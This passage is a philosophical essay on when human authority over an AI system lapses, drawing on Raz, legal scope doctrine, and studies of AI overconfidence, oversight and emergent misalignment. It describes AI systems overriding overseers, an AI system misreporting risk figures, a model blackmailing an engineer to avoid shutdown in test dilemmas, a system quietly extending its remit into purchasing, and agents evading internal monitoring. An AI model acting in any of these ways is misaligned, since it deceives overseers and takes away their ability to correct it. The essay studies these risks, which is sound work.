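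Civilian control of the military depended on politicians being able to ask about any detail that might matter politically, not on keeping them out of the details. An AI system's overseers need the same freedom, even if they rarely use it. They also need to understand enough to know what to ask, and the system can help by flagging details that carry unusual risks.

### When the state overrules a doctor

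The service conception can explain why experts should sometimes obey an order that looks wrong by the standards of their own field. In *Medical complicity and the legitimacy of practical authority*, Ehrenberg (2020) asks when a doctor should follow a lawful order to act against her best medical judgement of what a patient needs.

Some cases are easy because the doctor already has a medical reason to do what she is told. A doctor in an emergency room makes one patient wait because another is in greater danger, so an order to do so only tells her to do her job. Ehrenberg therefore looks for a case in which the state's reasons aren't medical. A new democratic government has overthrown a brutal dictator, who is seriously ill and in the care of a doctor. If she treats him, an insurrection will break out in one region, and many innocent people, including children, will die. The government is too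 weak to prevent it. The doctor doesn't know how tense the region is. The government orders her not to treat him.

Ehrenberg thinks the order could bind her. Everyone has a duty to prevent deaths on this scale, and here it outweighs her duty to her patient, so she will conform better to her reasons by obeying. She may know far more about the illness than any official, but her decision also depends on facts about the region that only the government has.

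The laboratory could face a much milder version. The director tells the AI system not to buy a reagent from the cheapest supplier, and she can't say why, because the police have told her in confidence that they are investigating the supplier for using forced labour. The system may be right that the reagent is the best one for the job and still have good reason to comply. Its skill at chemistry doesn't end her authority over the choice of reagent, because some of the relevant reasons have nothing to do with chemistry.

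The argument can also favour the expert. Ehrenberg assumes that each side lacks some of the other's knowledge, and he holds that an order is not legitimate when the needs of the particular patient would outweigh the reasons for it. If the director's preferred supplier sells a reagent that reacts violently with a solvent already in the synthesis robot, the system should tell her and hold off.

The argument is weakest on how the doctor could know which kind of case she is in. Ehrenberg specifies that the order is justified, but a government that merely hated the old dictator might issue the same order and give the same explanation. He answers that Raz's knowability condition doesn't require subjects always to be right about whether an order is legitimate. This doesn't help the doctor much, because she would still have to rely on evidence about the government's honesty and about what it was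 likely to know. The AI system is better placed than the doctor if it can ask someone other than the director, such as the institute's legal office, to confirm that a reason exists without revealing it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people who work in central banks, armies and hospitals grew up in the societies they serve. When an instruction leaves a gap, they usually fill it in a way that most people would find sensible. A governor or a general also has a reputation and a job to lose. An AI system may fill such a gap with something it picked up in training, and researchers have found that these systems' moral judgements can shift for irrelevant reasons.

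An AI system could also make far more decisions than a central bank. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year and publishes its reasons, so politicians and outside economists have weeks to argue about each decision. An AI system that writes code could make hundreds of small trade-offs between speed and security in a morning.

When an AI system gives too much or too little weight to a value, copying the system makes the problem worse. A doctor who cares too little about privacy has colleagues who mostly care more, but copies of one AI system in 400 laboratories would all make the same mistake.

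In one respect, though, value judgements in technical decisions may be easier to identify when an AI system makes the decisions than when people do. A committee cannot repeat last January's vote as if it cared twice as much about unemployment. A team can ask an AI system to repeat 1,000 decisions with the harm weighted at 19 and then at 99, and to list the ones that change, which are the decisions where the weight mattered. The test works only if the system uses the weights it receives, which the team would have to check separately.

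### Handing over risk and keeping the long run

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) proposes a similar division for the dangers of AI itself. It predicts that people will eventually be unable to supervise the most capable systems, and that a developer who has run out of time may have no better option than to defer to them. The AI systems would then do nearly all the work of building safe successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with outside threats such as rival projects and terrorists. People would keep "longer-run values-loaded decision making", such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Some group of people, or an institution that people run, would still be able to correct the systems.

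Redwood Research regards a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much prefer more time. It also describes a partial handover, in which people defer to AI systems on some tasks and keep others. They might keep strategy, for example, until the systems become good enough at it or people become too slow. Redwood's proposal mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

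Some long-run questions can clearly wait. An AI system can protect a data centre from thieves without a theory of how to divide up the galaxy. But reducing risk also involves value judgements in the short run. Redwood Research mentions that the systems could buy time by campaigning for policies, by coordinating with foreign adversaries or by sabotaging them. Sabotaging another country's computers could start a war, and few people would regard the decision to do so as merely technical.

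Inductive risk also arises here, with much larger stakes. Suppose the systems could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by delaying all advanced AI research for a year, but the research would have saved a million lives in that year. Whether to delay depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and on how much present lives count compared with future ones. Even if the systems could forecast both outcomes accurately, they would still have to make a value judgement to choose between them.

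Short-run decisions also affect who will make the long-run ones. Redwood Research suggests, as an example, that the systems might answer to part of the US government. People in other countries could reasonably object that this choice would already decide much of how Earth is governed.

Redwood Research's stated aim of preserving options suggests a better boundary than the one between strategy and values. The systems could make decisions that people can later reverse, such as patching a server, and refer irreversible ones, such as starting a war, to people. In an emergency, though, every option may be irreversible, including doing nothing. Redwood Research also wants the systems to be wise, and competent at philosophical work that people can't easily check, which suggests that the delegated decisions would include difficult value judgements.

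### Setting weights and referring cases

The most practical improvement is to write the weights down. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) do this for kidney transplants in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. In the United States, nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to people in waiting-list order, but the kidney deteriorates meanwhile. They can skip the order to save the kidney, but this means passing over people with a better claim to it.

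The system estimates the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. It gives wrongly keeping to the list a weight of 1 and wrongly skipping it a weight of *β*, so it keeps to the list if the chance is at least 1/(1 + *β*). Pollack and colleagues set *β* at 0.5, which counts saving a kidney as twice as important as respecting the order. The threshold is then two-thirds, so the system skips the list for a kidney with a 60 per cent chance of early acceptance. If both mistakes counted equally, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the system would keep to the list for the same kidney.

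Patients and doctors can object to the weight because it is written down. They could hardly do so if the system had learned it from thousands of past decisions. But a published weight can still be wrong. Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 themselves, and leave it to later research to find out what weight doctors and organ coordinators would choose.

In tests on past cases, explicit rules decided 93.5 per cent of the kidneys, and the system referred the other 6.5 per cent for individual review. It referred a kidney when its rules were too uncertain to place it above or below the threshold, or when they gave conflicting results. It did not check for cases where people would disagree about the weight. If the system estimates with high confidence that the chance is about 60 per cent, it skips the list without referring the kidney for review, although someone who cared more about the order of the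 list would object.

The research team could also have the system refer cases to it when its members disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose they can't agree on the harm of approving a harmful compound, but all put it at between 20 and 60 times the benefit of approving a safe one. The risk threshold for approval then lies between 1.6 and 4.8 per cent. The system can approve compounds below 1.6 per cent and reject those above 4.8 per cent, because everyone on the team would agree. It should refer a compound with a 3 per cent risk. If the system refers too many cases, the team can use its own decisions on them to narrow the range.

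A duty to report can reveal some of the choices that went into the 3 per cent. The system should report only the choices that could change the decision, since nobody would read a full list. For example, it should say if the risk falls to 1 per cent when it treats the borderline growths in a rat study as harmless. This works only if the system notices that it has made a choice and is honest about it.

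Dishonesty would be hard to catch. A system could get a compound approved by reporting a risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. Suppose it did this for 100 compounds and three turned out to be harmful, as expected at a 3 per cent risk. Three or more would be harmful nearly one time in five even if the risk were really 1.5 per cent, so the team would have little evidence of deception.

Some values should be fixed rules rather than weighted terms in the formula. No benefit can outweigh a volunteer's refusal to take a compound, so the team has to require consent and apply the weights only to the options that meet this requirement.

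## Who decides that authority has lapsed

Explicit weights and thresholds help only after someone has decided which choices belong to the research team and which to the AI system. Suppose the system tells the lead chemist that her instructions about synthesis routes no longer bind it because it now picks routes better than she does, and she disagrees. On Raz's account one of them is right, but neither can look up the answer, and they have to plan a synthesis that afternoon.

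Someone therefore needs boundary authority, the authority to decide which domains are still subject to human direction. A ruling on the boundary settles how everyone will act while they disagree about how well the chemist judges synthesis routes, though it doesn't change how well the chemist judges them.

### Authority that nobody can recognise

Under Raz's knowability condition, a person or body has authority over a matter only if its subjects can form reliable beliefs about whether it meets the other conditions for authority. People can't rely on an authority's help if they are guessing whom to obey. They needn't have investigated already, as long as a reasonable inquiry would give them the answer.

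The condition is harder to meet when authority is partial, because the subject also has to know where that authority ends. The AI system might know that the chemist has authority over something and still obey her about routes after that authority has lapsed, or ignore her about health records while she still has authority over them.

A strict reading of the condition also changes when authority lapses. Suppose the chemist is still slightly better than the system at choosing routes, but no trial the team could realistically run would show it. Because the system can't determine that she is better, she has no authority based on skill, even though she is better. Her authority would therefore end before the system overtook her, at about the point where their skill became too close to tell apart. Since AI systems change every few months, a team could spend much of its time unable to tell which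 is better.

An AI system can tell who has authority much more easily when that authority comes from a person's position. It can find out who runs the project by reading the staff list.

### Placani's three problems

Placani doubts that anyone can meet the condition, and distinguishes believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. In Michael Bratman's example, someone believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it before checking, because so much depends on its stability. People can also accept what they don't believe, as when scientists work with a theory they don't think is true. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis shows at most that people do better by acting *as if* someone had authority, which is a reason to accept the authority but not evidence that it is real.

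This seems the weakest of the three problems. For Raz, having authority largely consists in people doing better by treating one's directives as binding, so evidence that they do better is evidence of authority. The ladder is still a useful example for the AI system, which might reasonably believe that the chemist's authority over routes has lapsed and still not act on that belief until somebody has checked it.

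The next problem is incommensurable values, which made it unclear who should decide about a fifteen-year-old singer's surgery. The research team should seldom face this problem, since few people think an AI system choosing its own solvents matters in itself.

The last problem Placani raises is that Raz never fully explained "right reason", his phrase for what authority is supposed to help people conform to. People who understand it differently will disagree about whether an authority is helping. The chemist and the system may both count 40 of 50 routes as having produced the compound, but she may score six of those as failures because they filled the nursery with a bad smell. A trial can settle who is better at choosing routes only if both sides accept how the results are scored.

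Placani also mentions Margaret Martin's objection, similar to Hurd's and Quigley's, that constantly assessing an authority conflicts with pre-emption. A team can reduce this conflict by assessing and obeying at different times, for example by reviewing the record every three months and following the result in between.

### Must the subject believe it?

Kirby asks whether someone is under an authority only if they believe it meets Raz's conditions, and finds that Raz's writings support both answers.

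If people are subject to an authority only when they believe it deserves obedience, they are still relying on their own judgement when they obey it. But then a government has no authority over citizens who sincerely reject the values it acts on. Raz thought a good government did have authority over them, and counted Nazis and religious extremists among the people "we need a government to control".

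If a chemist had authority over an AI system only while the system believed she was the better judge of chemistry, the system would escape her authority by becoming overconfident, even though she was the person best placed to correct its mistake.

If belief isn't necessary, she keeps her authority despite the system's error. But then Raz can't say that obedience always preserves the subject's reliance on its own judgement, which was his reply to people who think authority and reason conflict.

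Raz sometimes suggested as a compromise that people of normal capacities need only be able "in principle" to see that an authority is justified. Kirby tests this by supposing that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true and that John Rawls, after studying it carefully, still can't accept it. One could say that Rawls would have accepted it if he had started from different beliefs, but much the same is true of a dog. The phrase is even less useful for AI systems, because developers can retrain them, so almost any system could "in principle" recognise almost any authority.

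Kirby also considers a reading on which a government has authority only over people who accept it, but may use force against the rest. Such a government can't punish the rest for breaking its laws, since those laws never bound them. That hardly matters to overseers who want to correct or stop an AI system rather than punish it, but under this reading the system has no reason to comply when the chemist isn't there.

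### The regress

The AI system has to use its own judgement, which is what is in doubt, to decide whether its overseers are better judges. In the earlier example of 100 decisions about private data, the system and its overseers disagreed on about 39. If the system marked its overseers' answers against its own, it would score them at about 61 per cent and itself at 100, although the overseers were right more often. The overseers could make the same mistake about the system. Bringing in another judge raises the question of how good that judge is, and so on.

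Deciding who is the better judge leads to a regress unless the answers can be tested by something other than a judge's opinion. For example, a technician who couldn't have planned either of two chemical synthesis routes can still weigh what each one produces. Where no such test exists, as with many moral questions, people may never be able to establish who is better, so they need a rule about who decides.

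### Scope and merits in law

Courts have long experience with rules of this kind. When someone challenges a public official's decision, an English court decides whether the official had jurisdiction to make it, but leaves the merits to the official. Grant (2017), in *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law*, argues that jurisdiction is the scope of legitimate authority in Raz's sense. On Grant's account, a decision within that scope pre-empts the judge's own view of the merits, so the judge must not even ask whether it was reasonable.

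One of the cases Grant discusses began in 2006, when the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped a corruption investigation into an arms deal with Saudi Arabia. The Saudis had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The High Court held that the director had acted unlawfully by giving in to the threat, but the House of Lords overturned that ruling in 2008. Lord Bingham explained that the issue was whether the law entitled the director to make his decision, and that it didn't matter whether the judges agreed with it.

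A research institute could copy this arrangement. If the chemist and the AI system both claimed authority to choose synthesis routes for some unusual class of compounds, a small panel would compare their results on earlier compounds of that class and assign the class to one of them. The panel would not consider the disputed route, so its members wouldn't need to know how to plan a synthesis, and neither side could win a disagreement about chemistry by presenting it as a disagreement about who has authority.

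The distinction takes discipline to maintain. After the 1969 case *Anisminic*, English courts came to treat nearly every legal mistake by a public body as a step outside its jurisdiction, which let them correct the mistake while claiming only to enforce the limits of that jurisdiction. The panel could likewise decide, after each failed synthesis, that such compounds had never been in the system's domain.

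In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even when the question is how far the agency's own power extends. (The Court gave up this form of deference in 2024.) Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that a court can't defer to an agency until the court has decided for itself that the agency is entitled to deference. His argument also applies to an AI system that claims boundary authority because it is the better judge. Its overseers can't accept that claim on the system's word without first assuming that the system is the better judge.

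Whatever an official body rules, however, the subject must still use its own judgement. Timothy Endicott argues in *Interpretation, jurisdiction, and the authority of law* (2007) that on Raz's account people must use their own judgement to work out an authority's jurisdiction and to interpret its directives. Even if the panel has ruled that the system decides on routes and the chemist decides on safety, the system still has to decide whether her latest instruction concerns routes or safety.

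### The AI system as judge

An AI system that decided for itself where human authority has lapsed would have to know how competent it is and how competent its overseers are. Most of the relevant experiments study how well AI systems know their own competence.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell better than chance which tasks they were likely to complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

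A team can work with a system that ranks tasks correctly but overrates its chances on all of them. If the routes it rates at 95 per cent actually succeed 80 per cent of the time, the chemist can read "95" as "80". But she can make that correction only if somebody has counted the successes. Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learned from their own failures when failing carried a penalty. Some became less overconfident and made much better choices about which tasks to attempt, but others learned little.

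AI agents can still be overconfident after they finish a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after completing a task. Gemini predicted a 77 per cent success rate but had succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Adversarial prompts reduced the overconfidence without eliminating it. A system this overconfident would claim authority over a domain from a chemist who was right 60 per cent of the time, even though she was right nearly three times as often.

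The overseers also need to know how the system will behave, for instance whether it would hide a mistake under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. The predictions were just as accurate when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" as when it was about the model itself. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Models tended to predict better behaviour than they showed, and greater scale made no detectable difference to how well they knew themselves specifically. If the research team's system promises to report its errors, the promise may therefore reflect little more than a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

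Teams can at least ask a model about its ability separately from testing it. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives a model a difficult question in one conversation and asks in another whether it could answer that question correctly, so that its attempt doesn't influence its assessment of its own ability.

### The overseers as judges

People often overrate themselves too, so these experiments don't show that the overseers would draw the boundary better. The overseers also have to assess a system that may be better than they are.

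Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, ask what other experts think, look at their qualifications, consider whether either has an interest in the answer, or check how often each has been right before. Goldman thought that past record might be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. For example, a novice can't calculate the date of the next solar eclipse but can see whether it happens when an expert predicted.

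The chemist can use the same method when the system predicts that a compound will decay within 18 months, by storing a sample and waiting. But by the time she has the result, the team will probably be using a different system. Asking several AI systems is quicker but less informative because, as Goldman points out, agreement is weak evidence when people simply repeat one another.

Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The human judges hadn't read the story, but they chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. The result is encouraging, but the judges lacked only information, and could have answered the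 questions themselves by reading the story. No amount of reading would let the chemist check some of the system's predictions.

Results are worse when the overseer is less capable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) used games between AI models to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. The overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debates, but only 10 per cent when it had to find a backdoor in code. If these figures carry over to human overseers, a team's ability to judge the boundary depends heavily on the kind of work, and checking code for deliberate sabotage is among the hardest kinds.

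*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which considers AI systems in government, argues that when one side is vastly more capable, checks that used to be independent begin to fail together because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. The research team may have code reviews, incident reports and an off switch. If nobody can recognise bad work, reviewers will miss it, nobody will report it, and the chemist won't know when to use the switch.

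### Independent evaluators

A third party deciding whether authority has lapsed has less to gain from the answer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements between OpenAI and four organisations. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication.

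Access of this kind can reveal what a company has missed. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the testing began, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

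Evaluators such as METR mostly examine AI systems and a developer's controls, but a boundary decision also requires measuring the overseers. METR can't say whether a particular chemist chooses better synthesis routes than the system she uses. Evaluators can also find it hard to assess a system more capable than they are, and they need the company's permission to access it. They only report what they find and have no power to decide anything.

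A local evaluator could fill part of the gap. The institute's safety office could repeat the trial of synthesis routes with 200 compounds instead of 50. If the system were again right 90 per cent of the time and the chemist 80, exactly one of them would be right on about 52 compounds, and the system would be the one that was right on about 36 of those. If the two were equally good, a result that favourable to the system would occur less than one time in a hundred. The office could do this without anyone who can plan a synthesis, as long as it knows how to run a fair trial.

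### When they disagree

Even an accurate comparison of skill isn't enough for an AI system to decide what to do about a particular disagreement. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 95 per cent of the time and its overseers 90 per cent, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 14 questions in every 100. The system will be right about 9.5 of those and the overseers about 4.5, so the system will be right in only about 68 per cent of disagreements (0.095/0.14), compared with 95 per cent of all questions.

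If the two mistakes did equal harm, 68 per cent would be enough to justify choosing the system's answer. But wrongly overriding the overseers can do much more harm than wrongly deferring to them, because the system has then made a mistake and prevented anyone from stopping it. If a wrong override does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system has to be right more than 10 times in 11, or about 91 per cent of the time, to justify overriding them. At 68 per cent, each override does, on average, net harm equal to about two and a half times the good a correct one does.

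To be right in 91 per cent of disagreements, the system would have to be right about 98.9 per cent of the time overall. The result also depends heavily on whether the system's estimate of its own accuracy is correct. If it estimates 95 per cent and the true figure is 85, it will be right in 39 per cent of disagreements, rather than the 68 per cent its estimate implies.

Shared errors slightly strengthen the system's case. If half of its mistakes are on questions its overseers also get wrong, it is right in 75 per cent of disagreements, still well below 91 per cent.

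The calculation is about overriding the overseers and isn't a reason against telling them that the system disagrees. Telling them takes a few minutes, and in this example two-thirds of the warnings would be correct.

### What developers tell their systems

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) distinguishes between disagreement and resistance. Claude doesn't have to accept its overseers' view of what is true or good. It may object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it considers sufficiently unethical, but it must not deceive, sabotage, or resist being shut down or retrained. The constitution allows that Claude might be confident, and even correct, that acting against human oversight would be good in some case. It still asks Claude not to, because people don't have Claude's evidence and need to be able to trust it on the evidence they do have.

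Anthropic asks whether people can know that an AI system deserves independence. This resembles Raz's knowability condition with the roles reversed, since Raz asked whether subjects could know that an authority deserved their obedience.

The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's principals disagree about safety. It bases this on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom at the company. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but it considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power a much larger step.

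OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI sets firm boundaries and keeps the models under human oversight, but argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This gives the model a small share in deciding where its instructions stop applying, because it has to recognise those situations.

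Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, is stricter. According to *THE Journal*, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The three companies differ over how much judgement a system should use within its limits, but all of them leave it to people to set those limits. None of these documents lets a system take over a domain because it has concluded it is the better judge there.

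### Judges in their own case

This arrangement makes the overseers judges in their own case. The chemist decides whether she is still competent to make the decisions, and she may not want to hear that she isn't. A company may keep control because it likes having it, or hand decisions over too early because it can sell a more independent product. The objection is more serious on Raz's account, because authority is supposed to serve its subjects, and here the authority itself decides whether it still serves them well.

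Letting the AI system decide wouldn't avoid the problem, because the system would be judging its own case and has a record of overconfidence. Courts sometimes have to judge their own case too. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court heard a dispute about federal judges' pay, which affected every judge who could have heard it. The Court relied on an old rule of necessity, under which a judge with an interest in a case may hear it if no disinterested judge is available.

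The better reason for letting the overseers decide is that their mistakes are usually easier to correct. Necessity explains only why someone with an interest in the decision may have to make it. If the chemist keeps choosing the routes for six months too long, the team loses some yield but can then change its mind. If the system takes over too early, it may be able to stop the team from correcting the mistake. The case for the overseers is weaker when delay does serious harm, such as when patients are waiting for the compound.

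The overseers can also bind themselves in advance. In January, the team could agree that the safety office will run its trial in June, decide what result would count as a clear lead, and promise to hand over routine routes if the system achieves it. The chemist could still refuse in June, but she would have to give the director her reasons. If those reasons were poor, her refusal wouldn't restore the authority she once had through skill. The system would still have good reason to leave the choice with her, because it is her project and her colleagues act on her decisions. But it could tell her and the director that it thinks she is wrong.

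## Whether a partial lapse spreads to other domains

Suppose the AI system shows a clear lead in the June trial, and the team agrees to hand over routine synthesis routes but nothing else. In July the system orders a reagent without asking, because one of its routes needs it. In August it switches to a cheaper supplier. By October the chemist has stopped reading the purchase orders, and the system is deciding which of the volunteers' blood results a doctor should review.

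### Stable boundaries

A boundary between domains is stable if it moves only when someone entitled to move it does so for good reason. At the current pace of progress, even a stable boundary could move several times a year. For example, a later trial might show that the system also chooses solvents better than the chemist, and the director might then hand that choice over. It is more worrying when the system extends its own powers, or when the chemist gives it control of purchasing only because she is tired of the emails.

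At first, only the behaviour spreads to other domains. The system stops deferring, or its overseers stop directing it, on matters such as the budget, over which the chemist still has authority. But her authority may disappear later as a result. Part of it depends on her colleagues acting on her decisions, and they may start acting on the system's instead. She may also lose skills she no longer uses.

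A partial lapse could spread to other fields because someone infers from a system's success in one field that its judgement is good in general, or because training in one field changes how the system behaves in others. Overseers may also get out of the habit of checking. Some fields are so closely linked that power over one is of little use without power over the next.

### Inferring good judgement from success elsewhere

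Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers who tested the claim found no such effect. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of someone who passes judgement in a field where he lacks expertise. An AI system would trespass in this sense if it reasoned that, because it plans syntheses better than the chemist, it must also be better at deciding how much risk the volunteers should run. The team could make the same inference about the system.

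Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts who make judgments outside their field often reply that their skills carry over. Psychologists have studied such transfer for more than a century, and they find it most reliably between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster. The evidence for transfer between very different fields is much weaker.

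Skill seems to decline gradually as tasks get further from an area of expertise. When Samuel Wineburg asked people to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, specialists in American history did best, other historians did less well, and school pupils did worst. By analogy, an AI system that is excellent at planning synthesis routes may be good at choosing solvents, passable at lab safety and poor at deciding what to tell a volunteer.

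A method can also carry over to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and about three-quarters gave a number. One child explained that adding was what you did in problems like this. A system trained to trade off yield against cost might similarly treat a volunteer's refusal as one more cost to minimise.

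Ballantyne's strongest reason for doubt is that trespassers have no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist claims she can play jazz, we should ask to hear some. People who know little about a field also tend to be bad at noticing how little they know, so their confidence is a poor substitute for a track record.

Unlike Pauling, a language model has been trained on a great deal of medicine, law and ethics as well as chemistry, so it rarely lacks a field's published evidence altogether. Inferring skill in ethics from skill in chemistry is therefore somewhat less reckless with an AI system than with a chemist. But *MoReBench* found almost no relationship between models' moral reasoning and their skill at mathematics or programming.

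How much the team should infer about a system's judgement of risk from its skill at chemical synthesis depends on how many poor judges of risk also have that skill. As an invented example, suppose that half of all AI systems judge risks to volunteers well, and that 90 per cent of these are also good at synthesis. If only 30 per cent of the other systems are good at synthesis, then learning that a system has this skill raises the chance that it judges risks well from 50 to 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of the others are good at synthesis, the chance rises only to about 53 per cent. As technical skill becomes common among leading systems, it becomes weaker evidence of competence in other areas.

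Some critics think the worry about trespassing goes too far. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to assign each field to a group of experts, and objects that Ballantyne ignores the benefits of outsiders. Zeynep Tufekci had no medical credentials when she questioned the official advice on masks, and she was right. A rule that kept the AI system silent about everything except synthesis would prevent this kind of criticism.

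But the rule could restrict decisions without restricting opinions. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne himself allows people to investigate questions outside their field, and recommends working with a colleague who knows it. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, cites Mikkel Gerken's guideline that expert witnesses who stray into another speciality should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony. The AI system could do the same by telling the chemist that nobody has tested it on risks to volunteers. She could then consider its argument without assuming that its record in synthesis makes it reliable on ethics.

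### Training that spreads

A system could also stop deferring without inferring anything, because training in one field had changed its behaviour in others. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of studies, starting with one by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, in which further training on a narrow set of data made a model misbehave broadly. This is usually called emergent misalignment. In the original study, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to give hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

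How the training data presents the behaviour matters. Betley and colleagues found that the broad change did not occur when users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to slip flaws into a stranger's program learns to be the kind of assistant that harms people, while a model trained to help a teacher does not. If so, an AI system could learn to choose synthesis routes for itself without becoming less obedient elsewhere, as long as the training presented this as something the team had asked it to do. Training that rewarded it for overriding a chemist's objections would be much riskier.

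In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that explanations matter. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A developer might therefore give two systems the same practice at choosing routes, yet one could learn that it decides because the team has delegated the choice, and the other that it decides because it is cleverer than the team. The second explanation would apply to any field in which the system thought it was cleverer.

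The spread is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training caused much more misalignment on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected from the model's internal activity on them before the training. If the same is true of deference, a developer might be able to estimate which fields are most at risk before changing anything. This is an extrapolation, because a justified loss of deference is different from misalignment.

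Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training at OpenAI. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks of deception, reward hacking and other failures than a model given the same amount of training without this data. When they trained the traits only in conversations about health, the model also improved on tests unrelated to health. The training made the model harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but no harder to steer in helpful ways.

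If an AI system's willingness to accept correction spreads easily from one domain to another, that is encouraging for a team that wants the system to accept correction everywhere. But the trait may then be difficult to switch off in one domain alone, which would be a problem for a team that wants the system to ignore instructions about routes and follow instructions about health records.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training a model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training cases also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on similar cases did not improve the model's results in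 separate audits of its behaviour, so the developers could have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one.

Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well on the fictional cases, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better in the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped in situations very unlike those in the training material. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than giving examples of it.

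They also trace the original misbehaviour largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary conversations, and it did not carry over well enough to tasks in which the model used tools, though nobody had intended to separate the two. The laboratory should therefore not assume that a system that defers to the chemist when they discuss health records will also defer when it has access to the database.

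Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic than Jagadeesh and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses Anthropic's research into what happens inside models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible because good traits can improve most benchmark scores and still fail in the unusual cases that worry an interpretability team.

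None of these studies directly tests domain-limited deference, which would require training a model to follow its own judgement in one field and then checking whether it still deferred in others. The studies do show that the effects of training can be broader or narrower than the training itself, so the team can't assume either that a lapse will spread or that it won't. The best available protection is probably to explain the limit and the reason for it during training, and to include examples from several fields in which the system disagrees and still defers.

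### When people stop checking

Overseers may lose control of a field even if the system doesn't change. After a system has planned 200 good syntheses in a row, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and checking its purchase orders may feel that way too.

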